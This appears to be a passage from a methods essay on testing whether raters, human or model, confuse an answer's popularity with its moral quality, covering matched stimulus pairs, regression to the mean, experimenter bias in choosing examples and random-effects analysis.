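*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* is a more recent example of careful practice. Davide Liga and two colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases, one better than the other. In a moral pair, for example, someone comforts a crying child in one phrase and mocks the child in the other. Other pairs differ in prudence, manners, taste or use of evidence, such as verifying a surprising statistic rather than simply trusting it. A final group contrasts good and bad situations in which nobody's conduct is being judged.

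The two versions of a pair differ by one to three tokens (words or word fragments). The moral pairs and the pairs about other standards use the same four sentence patterns in similar proportions. To match the groups further, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of non-moral candidate pairs and kept the set closest to the moral pairs in average length and in the size and position of the changed words. A tester could use the same procedure to match popular and unpopular views.

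Five annotators then judged 242 pairs without knowing what each pair was meant to show. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended version as better and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. They had set this rule before seeing any ratings.

They kept 227 pairs and rejected 15, of which nine were meant to be moral and six were meant to involve another standard. All 15 failed because too few annotators saw the intended kind of standard in them, not because annotators disagreed about which version was better. A test of popularity therefore needs annotators to agree on which kind of standard an answer violates, as well as on whether it is bad. If half the raters think an answer is immoral and the other half think it is merely foolish, its low average rating doesn't measure only moral quality, and asking them only which version is better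 would not reveal the problem.

The annotators also agreed much more on which version was better than on how much worse the other one was. Their agreement was 0.977 on the first question and 0.335 on the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If 0.335 is roughly the reliability of one person's severity rating, averaging five ratings gives a reliability of about 0.72, and averaging 20 gives about 0.91. Matching answers on severity therefore takes more annotators than finding out which answer is worse.

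AI systems were poor replacements for the panel at this task. Three language models answered the annotators' form, and a majority of them would have kept 14 of the 15 rejected pairs, but they agreed closely with the annotators on the clear cases. Liga and colleagues found that the models also agreed with one another more than people did, so adding more models may not help a tester find ambiguous items.

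A later part of the study shows that even careful matching can leave differences in subject matter. The researchers found a few hundred neurons, small processing units inside a model, that seemed partly specific to morality. Disabling them in Llama-3.2-1B weakened the model's preference for the better version by 9% in moral pairs and 1% in pairs about other standards. They then wrote "twins", moral and non-moral pairs that share a scenario and differ only in who bears the consequences, such as failing to fasten your child's seatbelt or your own. On the twins, the preference fell by 5.9% in the moral pairs and 5.4% in the others, which shows that the neurons had mostly been responding to the subject matter of the original moral pairs.

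Twins could also help control for popularity. One answer might say it is fine to keep extra change when the shop absorbs the loss, and its twin might say it is fine when the cashier pays for it. A tester using a standard based on harm to individuals could label the first right and the second wrong. If a survey found that most people accept both, perhaps because few think about the cashier's wages, the pair would supply one popular answer that is right and one that is wrong, in almost the same words.

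### When rare cells come from noisy pretests

Few outputs are popular but morally wrong, or unpopular but morally right, so a tester may run a small pretest on many candidates and pick those whose scores best fit either description. Some of them will have gotten those scores by chance, and a second pretest will usually give them scores closer to the average. This is called regression to the mean. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* describes the same problem in perception research, where some trials get the lowest visibility rating only because of noise.

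Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, gives a simple rule for the size of the shift. Measure each score by how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. If two measurements correlate at $r$, a score of $z$ on one predicts a score of $rz$ on the other. For two pretests with the same mean $\mu$ and the same spread, a view that scores $x$ in the first should on average score

$$\mu + r(x - \mu)$$

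in the second.

Suppose right views have an average popularity of 70% and wrong views 30%, and true popularity varies around each average with a standard deviation of about 12 points. If 20 people judge each view, two pretests correlate at about 0.6, and with 200 people they correlate at about 0.94. The tester picks views that scored exactly 75% or 25% in the first pretest.

| Cell | First pretest | Expected on retest, 20 people per view | Expected on retest, 200 people per view |
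|---|---|---|---|
| Popular-right | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Popular-wrong | 75% | 57% | 72% |
| Unpopular-right | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Unpopular-wrong | 25% | 27% | 25% |

After the small pretest the cells look balanced, but the right views are actually more popular on average than the wrong ones, by 58% to 42%. Pretest and true popularity differ most in the rare cells, because the views there scored furthest from their group's average. Suppose the intended 50-point gap in popularity would raise ratings by 1.4 points. The tester would then underestimate the popularity effect, at about 0.8 points instead of 1.4, and overestimate the moral effect, at about 3.0 instead of 2.6.

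A large pretest of every candidate view nearly solves the problem. If that is too expensive, a tester can screen the candidates with a small pretest, then measure the selected views again with new people and use only the new results in the analysis. Averaging the two pretests would bring back some of the chance error that influenced which views were selected.

The same effect can look like conformity. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, had 13 students rate 280 faces for attractiveness. After each rating, the students were told that a group's average rating was on the screen but invisible to them. A computer secretly assigned each face a group rating higher than, lower than or equal to the student's own. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved toward the group ratings they had never seen.

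This happened because the group rating shown for a face with a very low first score was usually higher than that score, and low scores tend to rise on a second attempt anyway. When Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first scores, or controlled for the first score in a regression, the apparent conformity disappeared. Testers risk the same mistake if they ask for a moral rating, tell raters that most people disagree with it, and ask again. They can avoid it by choosing the stated share at random, regardless of the first rating. A group that rates twice without seeing a figure shows how much scores change on their own.

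### Asking what is right and what people think

Even a balanced set of answers won't separate popularity from moral quality if the rating question mixes them. *Social Chemistry 101* collects separate ratings of the moral judgment a rule expresses about an act and of how many people would agree, which helps. But its judgment scale describes the middle option, "Expected / OK", as "Normal; generally expected by society", and its description of "Bad" includes "Frowned upon". An annotator who follows these descriptions has to consider popularity when choosing a moral category.

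Russo and colleagues told models to decide whether behaviour was "morally ACCEPTABLE or UNACCEPTABLE". The word "morally" helps, but raters can still read "acceptable" as "what people accept". "Right" and "wrong" are probably safer, and raters may need an explicit reminder to give their own view.

Cho and colleagues told their grammar raters what to count, namely the number of errors, but gave their morality raters only a description of the two ends of the scale. That is sensible for studying people's own moral standards, but it leaves raters free to decide whether other people's opinions matter. A tester could make the difference clear with two questions:

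- "In your own judgment, is the view in this answer morally right or wrong?"
- "Out of 100 adults in this country, how many would agree with this view?"

The second question gives raters somewhere to record that an answer is unpopular, so they may be less likely to lower its moral score for that reason. It could also have the opposite effect by drawing their attention to popularity, especially if it comes first. To find out, the tester could randomly split raters into two groups and give one only the moral question and the other both questions, with the moral question first for every answer. If popularity affects moral scores less in the second group, some of the effect came from an unclear question, and the company can reduce it by changing the form.

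## What goes wrong when experimenters choose the examples

Even with a clear question and well-matched cells, someone has to write the answers or pick them from a larger collection, and that person usually knows what result to expect. This can bias the examples even if they don't cheat. A tester who expects raters to punish unpopular views will probably think first of unpopular views that raters would punish.

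### Writers with opposite hypotheses

An experiment published in 2012 measured this kind of bias directly. It used the hypothesis that saying a group, such as a company, believes or intends something sounds more natural than saying it feels something. The researchers gave each of 19 Yale undergraduates either this hypothesis or its opposite. Each student then wrote sentences of both kinds for a study, and 240 people rated online how natural the sentences sounded.

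| Writers' hypothesis | Beliefs and intentions | Feelings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.65 | 4.83 | 0.82 |
| Opposite | 5.29 | 5.19 | 0.10 |

The first group of writers reproduced the expected effect, and the second found essentially no difference. The interaction between the writers' hypothesis and sentence type was statistically significant ($F(1,17) = 7.78$, $p \approx 0.01$).

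A writer can produce such a result while following the instructions. "The company feels proud of its new factory" and "the company feels dizzy" both describe a feeling, but the first sounds ordinary and the second absurd. The raters saw only the sentences, so the students could not have influenced them through tone of voice or facial expression.

The analysis sensibly treated each writer as one piece of evidence, but 19 writers is a small number. The two differences in the table are 0.72 points apart, and the F value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 points. The bias could therefore be small, or larger than the effect the students were studying. The experiment also had no writers without a hypothesis, so it can't show which group came closer to an unbiased result. The first group may have exaggerated a small difference, the second may have hidden a real one, or both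 may have happened.

A much larger project by Justin Landy and colleagues (2020) shows how much results can depend on who writes the materials. Up to 15 research teams independently designed studies to test the same five hypotheses, on subjects including moral judgment. The organisers randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the versions. For four of the five hypotheses, some teams' materials produced a statistically significant effect in one direction and other teams' materials produced one in the opposite direction. The teams may have honestly interpreted a hypothesis in different ways, so the disagreement needn't reflect bias. Still, a result from one team's examples may depend as much on the examples as on whether the hypothesis is true.

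### Impure stories that were also weird

According to moral foundations theory, people judge acts by several distinct concerns, including harm and purity. One argument for separating these two comes from stories about accidents. People judge someone who puts poison in a colleague's coffee much less harshly if it was an accident, but they judge someone who accidentally rinses their mouth with urine only slightly less harshly than someone who does it on purpose.

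According to Sweetman and McManus's *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, Gray and Keeney found in 2015 that the standard impure acts in these stories were weirder and less severe than the standard harmful ones. When they controlled for both features, an act's weirdness predicted judgments of a person's character better than whether the act was harmful or impure.

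Three defenders of the theory, Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto, criticised Gray's research programme in a reply on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They said that Gray and his colleagues had tested a caricature in which each moral concern works in isolation, so that an act that seems both impure and harmful would count against the theory. They hold that the concerns can overlap and that culture shapes them. They also criticised a series of experiments, each with 79 to 111 participants, that counted political moderates as conservatives and then found few differences between conservatives and liberals.

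These are reasonable objections to Gray's broader claim that all moral judgment is about harm, but they don't address the narrower point that the impure stories were weirder. Researchers had to vary weirdness itself to test that point.

Earlier research had found that people condemn a harmful act more when there is more of it, but condemn an impure act about equally whatever the amount. *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity* (Boots, 2025), a master's project with 314 participants, tested whether weirdness explains this difference. If it does, making harmful acts weird should make the amount matter less. Boots therefore added stories of weird harmful acts, such as a man throwing a microwave at a cow, and presented every act in a small or a large amount. Participants rated wrongness from 1 to 100.

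| Kind of act | Small amount | Large amount | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 68.5 | 80.2 | 11.7 |
| Harmful and weird | 72.7 | 81.9 | 9.2 |
| Impure | 73.4 | 75.3 | 1.9 |

Ratings of weird harms changed much more like those of ordinary harms than like those of impure acts. Weird harms and impure acts started from nearly the same rating, so a lack of room at the top of the scale can't explain why ratings of the impure acts barely rose.

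Boots concludes that weirdness can't account for the difference between harm and purity. That seems right for most of the difference, but weirdness might explain up to about a third of it. In his statistical model, the amount mattered 3.2 points less for weird harms than for ordinary ones, and 10.4 points less for impure acts than for ordinary harms. Acts can also be weird in different ways. Throwing a microwave at a cow is almost comical, while touching a corpse inappropriately, one of the impure acts, is disturbing.

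An earlier experiment had used better-matched stories, such as one in which a person leaving a crowded lift either farts or presses all the buttons. It found no significant difference in how much intent mattered for harmful and impure acts, but it included only 14 acts. Sweetman and McManus expanded the set to 70 and analysed ratings from 226 people on a scale from 0 to 6. Intent changed wrongness ratings by 0.49 points more for harmful acts than for impure ones (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). Adjusting for weirdness reduced this difference to 0.39.

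The earlier experiment's estimate was almost the same, at 0.51, but its interval ran from −0.03 to 1.06, so the supposed contradiction was largely a difference in precision. Sweetman and McManus conclude that the original stories exaggerated the effect but didn't create it. The impure acts in their own stories were still 0.72 points weirder than the harmful ones, which shows how hard it is to match stories by judgment alone.

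### The same schoolyard examples for everyone

Researchers can also inherit a narrow set of examples without noticing. Turiel designed his test of moral and conventional rules for young children, so its harmful acts were schoolyard misdeeds such as pulling hair. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, point out that later researchers kept using such examples with adults, even imprisoned psychopathic murderers. The claim that people consider harmful acts wrong everywhere, whatever authorities permit, therefore rested almost entirely on schoolyard cases.

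Kelly and colleagues wrote stories about slavery, whipping and other harms, and recruited 1,635 people online. Each person read two versions of one story. With this wider range of harms, people's answers did not follow the pattern found with schoolyard cases, and the researchers took this as preliminary grounds for doubting many of the earlier conclusions.

Their own examples have a weakness, because they vary more than popularity. In one story, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor 300 years ago, when no law forbids it and almost everyone thinks it appropriate. In the other version, an officer does the same on an American cargo ship in 2004. A participant who judges the first officer more leniently may be responding to the date, the law or public opinion, or may think he had less chance to know better. To isolate popularity, a tester would need another version set 300 years ago in which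 whipping is equally legal but most people condemn it.

### Cases with the relevant facts already picked out

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that most AI ethics tests use cases in which someone has already selected the morally relevant facts. In ordinary life, a person has to notice that someone is injured and recognize that the day of the week doesn't matter. A system doesn't have to make that distinction when the test writer has left out the irrelevant details.

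Kilov and colleagues first took 12 cases from published work and asked six models and 22 people without philosophical expertise to analyse them. The tasks included identifying the relevant features, weighing them and reaching a conclusion. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task. GPT-4o's biggest advantage was in identifying relevant features, but it was modest, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons.

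The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people at finding those features. This suggests that the tidy cases had made the models look better than they were. But the first set came from published sources that the models may have seen in training, so the new cases' unfamiliarity could explain part of the reversal. All six models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also now old, and current ones may do better.

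For each of the published cases, the researchers picked the best of four to six human responses but used the first response from each model. This deliberate quality check made the contest harder for the models, because the human responses in the first experiment were probably better than typical ones.

Tidy cases could also make popularity seem less influential than it is, because they make the relevant facts easy to notice. A short item might say that a customer kept extra change and that the cashier had to pay for it. In a real conversation, the cashier's loss might come up once in the middle of a long message, and a rater who missed it would have more reason to rely on what most people do. A tester could write short and long versions of some items and compare the popularity effect in each.

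### When the tester's opinion is the answer key

The 2012 experiment asked people how natural a sentence sounded, so no answer could be wrong. But a four-cell test has an answer key, and if testers base it on their own moral opinions, any disagreement with a rater counts as the rater's mistake.

Suppose a utilitarian tester labels 20 unpopular answers "right". A rater rejects eight of them because she believes parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. The tester gives her a score of 60%. A second tester who shares her view would label those eight answers "wrong" and give her 100% for the same ratings.

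Letting the experimenter's opinion set the labels is a bigger problem in a test of popularity than in most other tests, because the experimenter's disagreements with the majority are concentrated in the two cells that matter. An unpopular-right answer becomes one that the experimenter accepts and most people reject, and a popular-wrong answer becomes one that the experimenter rejects and most people accept. A rater who shares the majority's opinions, but has never thought about what the majority believes, will fail most of the items in both cells, so she will look just like someone who copies the crowd.

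Asking raters for their own views beforehand helps to tell these two kinds of rater apart. The tester should also describe the score literally, for instance as "agreed with the utilitarian label on 60% of answers", rather than call it accuracy. The tester should then relabel every answer by a rival standard and repeat the analysis. Some answers will change cells, but if the estimated effect of popularity is about the same under both standards, the tester's moral theory is unlikely to be responsible for it.

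Testers may also want to change a label after seeing the ratings, for example when 95% of raters reject an answer labelled "right". Sometimes the label was a mistake, but reconsidering only the labels that raters reject makes the answer key depend partly on popularity. It is better to settle the labels before collecting any ratings.

### Sympathetic and repellent views

A written standard still leaves the tester free to choose among the views that satisfy it. Suppose the standard is a simple form of utilitarianism, in which only total well-being matters. The four answers below are all right by that standard but unpopular in a hypothetical survey. The scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented.

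| Unpopular answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| "You ought to give a third of your salary to people in extreme poverty." | 6.1 |
| "You ought to spend your holiday savings on mosquito nets for strangers." | 6.3 |
| "You ought to push one man off a bridge if that will save five others." | 2.4 |
| "You ought to let your mother drown if that is the only way to save two strangers." | 2.0 |

Suppose that popular answers with the same label average 6.0. A tester who picked only the first two unpopular answers would find that they score 0.2 points higher than the popular ones, and might conclude that raters are open to unconventional ideas. If the tester picked only the last two, the unpopular answers would score 3.8 points lower, and the conclusion might be that raters punish dissent. Across all four, unpopular answers score 1.8 points lower.

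We can't tell from these numbers how popularity affects ratings. Raters may admire generosity and recoil from killing, in which case they would give the same scores without knowing what other people think. The scores for the last two answers mainly measure how many raters reject utilitarianism in extreme cases.

The same thing can happen with unpopular answers that the standard labels wrong. "Never tell a lie, even to save a life" is wrong by this standard, but many raters would respect the person who said it. They would judge a defence of torturing prisoners for fun much more harshly. By choosing different examples, a tester can therefore make raters look tolerant or harsh towards unpopular answers, whether right or wrong by the standard, while still following the written standard exactly.

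### Why more raters cannot make up for few answers

Recruiting more raters, as testers often do when a result is in doubt, may not help. Wells and Windschitl explained why in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999). If a study compares one man with one woman, it has in effect a sample of one, however many people take part, because any difference might come from something peculiar to that man or that woman.

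Research on child witnesses is one example. Some studies found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, some found the opposite, and others found no difference. Most had used a single child and a single adult reading from the same script. A later study filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven jurors rate each one. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so studies with one of each would be expected to disagree.

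Wells and Windschitl also asked students and psychology faculty to evaluate a fictional study in which passers-by gave directions to a man more often than to a woman. Some read only about "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", while others read their names, Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Participants generally overlooked the problem of using only one man and one woman unless it was rather obvious. Testers could likewise name the specific examples when they describe their own results. The claim "raters gave unpopular answers lower scores" is easier to question when written as "raters gave the answer about meat a lower score than the answer about extra change".

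For a four-cell test, we can work out how much the number of answers limits precision. Suppose each cell has $n$ answers, and $J$ raters score all of them. The popularity effect is the average of the $2n$ popular answers minus the average of the $2n$ unpopular ones, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nJ}}.$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is how much answers within a cell differ, $\sigma_s$ is how much the popularity effect differs between raters, and $\sigma_e$ is the remaining noise. Adding raters shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. If $\sigma_q$ is 1 point, the standard error can't fall below $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 with 4 answers per cell and about 0.22 with 20. The table assumes $\sigma_s$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_e$ is 1.5.

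| Answers per cell | 25 raters | 100 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

With 20 answers per cell and 25 raters, the tester collects 2,000 ratings and gets a standard error of 0.25. The standard error is twice as large with 4 answers per cell and 1,000 raters, even though the tester pays for 16,000 ratings.

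In the worked example of a balanced test, at most 0.4 points of the popularity effect could have come from raters being swayed. A tester needs a standard error of about 0.14 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. That requires at least 49 answers per cell, or 196 in all, even with unlimited raters.

Sweetman and McManus found the same kind of limit when they simulated the earlier experiment on intent. With the experiment's 14 acts, the chance of detecting a small effect stopped improving at about 250 participants and never rose above 25%. With 70 acts, 224 participants were enough for an 80% chance of detecting it.

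They got to 70 by writing four variations on each of the original 14 acts, such as pulling the emergency brake when leaving an underground train. Variations probably share some peculiarities of the original. If half of the variance between acts were shared within these groups of five, the 70 acts would provide only about as much information as 23 unrelated ones. Likewise, rewording one unpopular opinion 20 times doesn't give a tester 20 independent answers.

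The tester needs fewer answers when each answer stays the same and only the stated share of people who agree with it changes. Anything peculiar to an answer then affects both versions equally and cancels out. The effect of the stated share can still vary from one answer to another. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, 16 answers bring the standard error of the average effect down to about 0.08, given enough raters.

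### What a random-effects model can and can't fix

The usual statistical remedy is a model with random effects for both raters and answers. The regression for the four-cell test already includes a term $r_j$ for each rater and a term $q_i$ for each answer. Treating these terms as random effects means assuming that the raters and answers were drawn from larger populations, and estimating how much each population varies. The uncertainty estimate then accounts for how much the result might change if another tester used new raters and new answers.

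Ignoring differences between answers can change the conclusion. With 4 answers per cell, 1,000 raters and the figures above, the standard error would come out at about 0.03 instead of the correct 0.50.

The statistical model also has to let the effect being studied vary between examples. Boots's model let stories differ in how wrong they seemed overall, but not in how much their ratings changed with the amount of the act. With only ten stories of each kind, his estimates of the differences between harmful and impure acts are therefore probably less precise than they appear.

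Random effects don't correct for biased selection. If a tester chooses 80 repellent unpopular answers, the model will treat them as a fair sample of unpopular answers and give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Choosing another 80 the same way makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

Simonsohn (2025) objects in *Stimulus Plots* that earlier advice on choosing examples paid little attention to how researchers should choose them, and implicitly treated any set as a representative sample. He adds that mixed models (models with random effects) assume that the true effects of different examples are distributed symmetrically around their average, although there is no reason why they should be.

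### Who writes the answers and who picks them

Hiring writers who don't know the hypothesis is the simplest precaution against biased writing, but a writer asked for "an unpopular answer that is right by this standard" can probably guess what the test is about. It is safer to ask writers for a range of answers to moral questions without mentioning popularity. A survey and a separate group of labellers can then sort the answers into cells.

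This takes many answers. In the earlier collection of 200 answers, each of the two rare cells held a tenth, so a tester who wants 49 answers per cell would have to start with about 490. Writers who don't know the hypothesis also have their own moral tastes. If most of them admire strict vegetarians and find strict libertarians cold, their unpopular answers may reflect that.

A second option is to use teams with opposed views. One team might expect raters to punish unpopular answers and the other not, or one might be utilitarian and the other believe in strict duties. If each team can veto the other's answers, they will remove the obviously slanted ones, but also many of the contested ones. This may leave a bland set from which the tester can learn little about unpopular views.

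It seems better to let each team supply half of the answers and to report the two halves separately. If one team's answers give a popularity effect of 1.8 points and the other's give 1.0, the reader learns how much the measured effect depends on who chose the answers. The true effect isn't necessarily the midpoint of 1.4, since one team's bias may be stronger. The teams may also share assumptions that neither notices, especially if both work for the same company.

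Testers can also write down the selection rule before they see any ratings. For example, they might draw 49 answers at random from all those that the labellers call right and at most 30% of the public accepts. A fixed rule prevents testers from dropping awkward answers later, but it can't correct a biased pool of candidates. Testers can also write a biased rule, such as one that removes most of the repellent views by excluding "offensive" answers.

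An experimenter's choice of examples can still affect the results when the analysis is fixed in advance. Boots registered his design, hypothesis, sample size, exclusions and analysis before the study. He chose his 30 stories from 40 candidates after 176 people had rated the candidates for harm, impurity and weirdness. The procedure is sensible, but readers would need to know exactly how he weighed those ratings to judge whether another researcher would have chosen the same stories.

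### Sampling or matching

Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis disagree with the standard advice to collect a large sample of examples. They think researchers should worry less about whether their examples resemble the ones they left out, and more about whether the examples have an effect for the reason the hypothesis gives. In their view, five to ten well-chosen examples can be more than enough in many situations. They call their method for choosing examples Mix-and-Match.

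The disagreement with Wells and Windschitl is narrower than it first appears, because both sides worry that something other than the supposed cause produces the effect. Wells and Windschitl mainly want to avoid mistaking the peculiarities of one example for a feature of the whole category, and using many examples prevents that mistake. But a larger sample doesn't remove a difference between the categories themselves. Unpopular views are usually less familiar than popular ones, so a random sample of 500 unpopular views would also be less familiar on average. Separating popularity from familiarity requires careful matching or a design that changes only popularity.

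If the company wants to know how many points unpopular answers lose in its own rating process, it should draw a large random sample of the answers its system gives. If it wants to know whether unpopularity itself causes the loss, it needs matched answers, though it may need fewer of them. Even then, five to ten would be too few to estimate a small effect precisely if the matched pairs differ much from one another.

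Simonsohn and his co-authors also recommend looking at the result for each example, using what they call a stimulus plot. One panel shows the two averages for every pair of examples. The other shows the differences between those averages, sorted from smallest to largest, next to the spread that chance alone would produce if every pair had the same true effect. Some spread is normal, just as five people who each toss a coin 20 times probably won't all get exactly ten heads.

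One example is a study of when people think it is acceptable to reveal someone else's secret wrongdoing. Across 20 pairs of stories, people found this more acceptable when the wrongdoing was intentional (average 3.20) than when it was not (2.55). But in nearly half of the pairs, intent had little or no effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose because of emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to get him help rather than expose a wrongdoer.

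An average effect near zero can also hide large effects in individual examples. In a study of how people choose partners for a task, participants chose Black partners 22% of the time in one pose and 23% in another, and the original researchers concluded that pose made no difference. But pose had a significant effect for about half of the individual photographs, some in each direction. Participants chose one man 47% of the time in a closed posture and 13% in an open one.

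In a four-cell test, a plot like this would quickly show the problem with the sympathetic and repellent views, because the answers would form two clusters. It would also show whether the whole popularity effect came from two or three answers. The plot can't show why an answer is unusual, and Simonsohn describes his own explanations as speculation. A tester who suspects that one answer measures something other than popularity should keep it in the reported results and test the suspicion with new answers.
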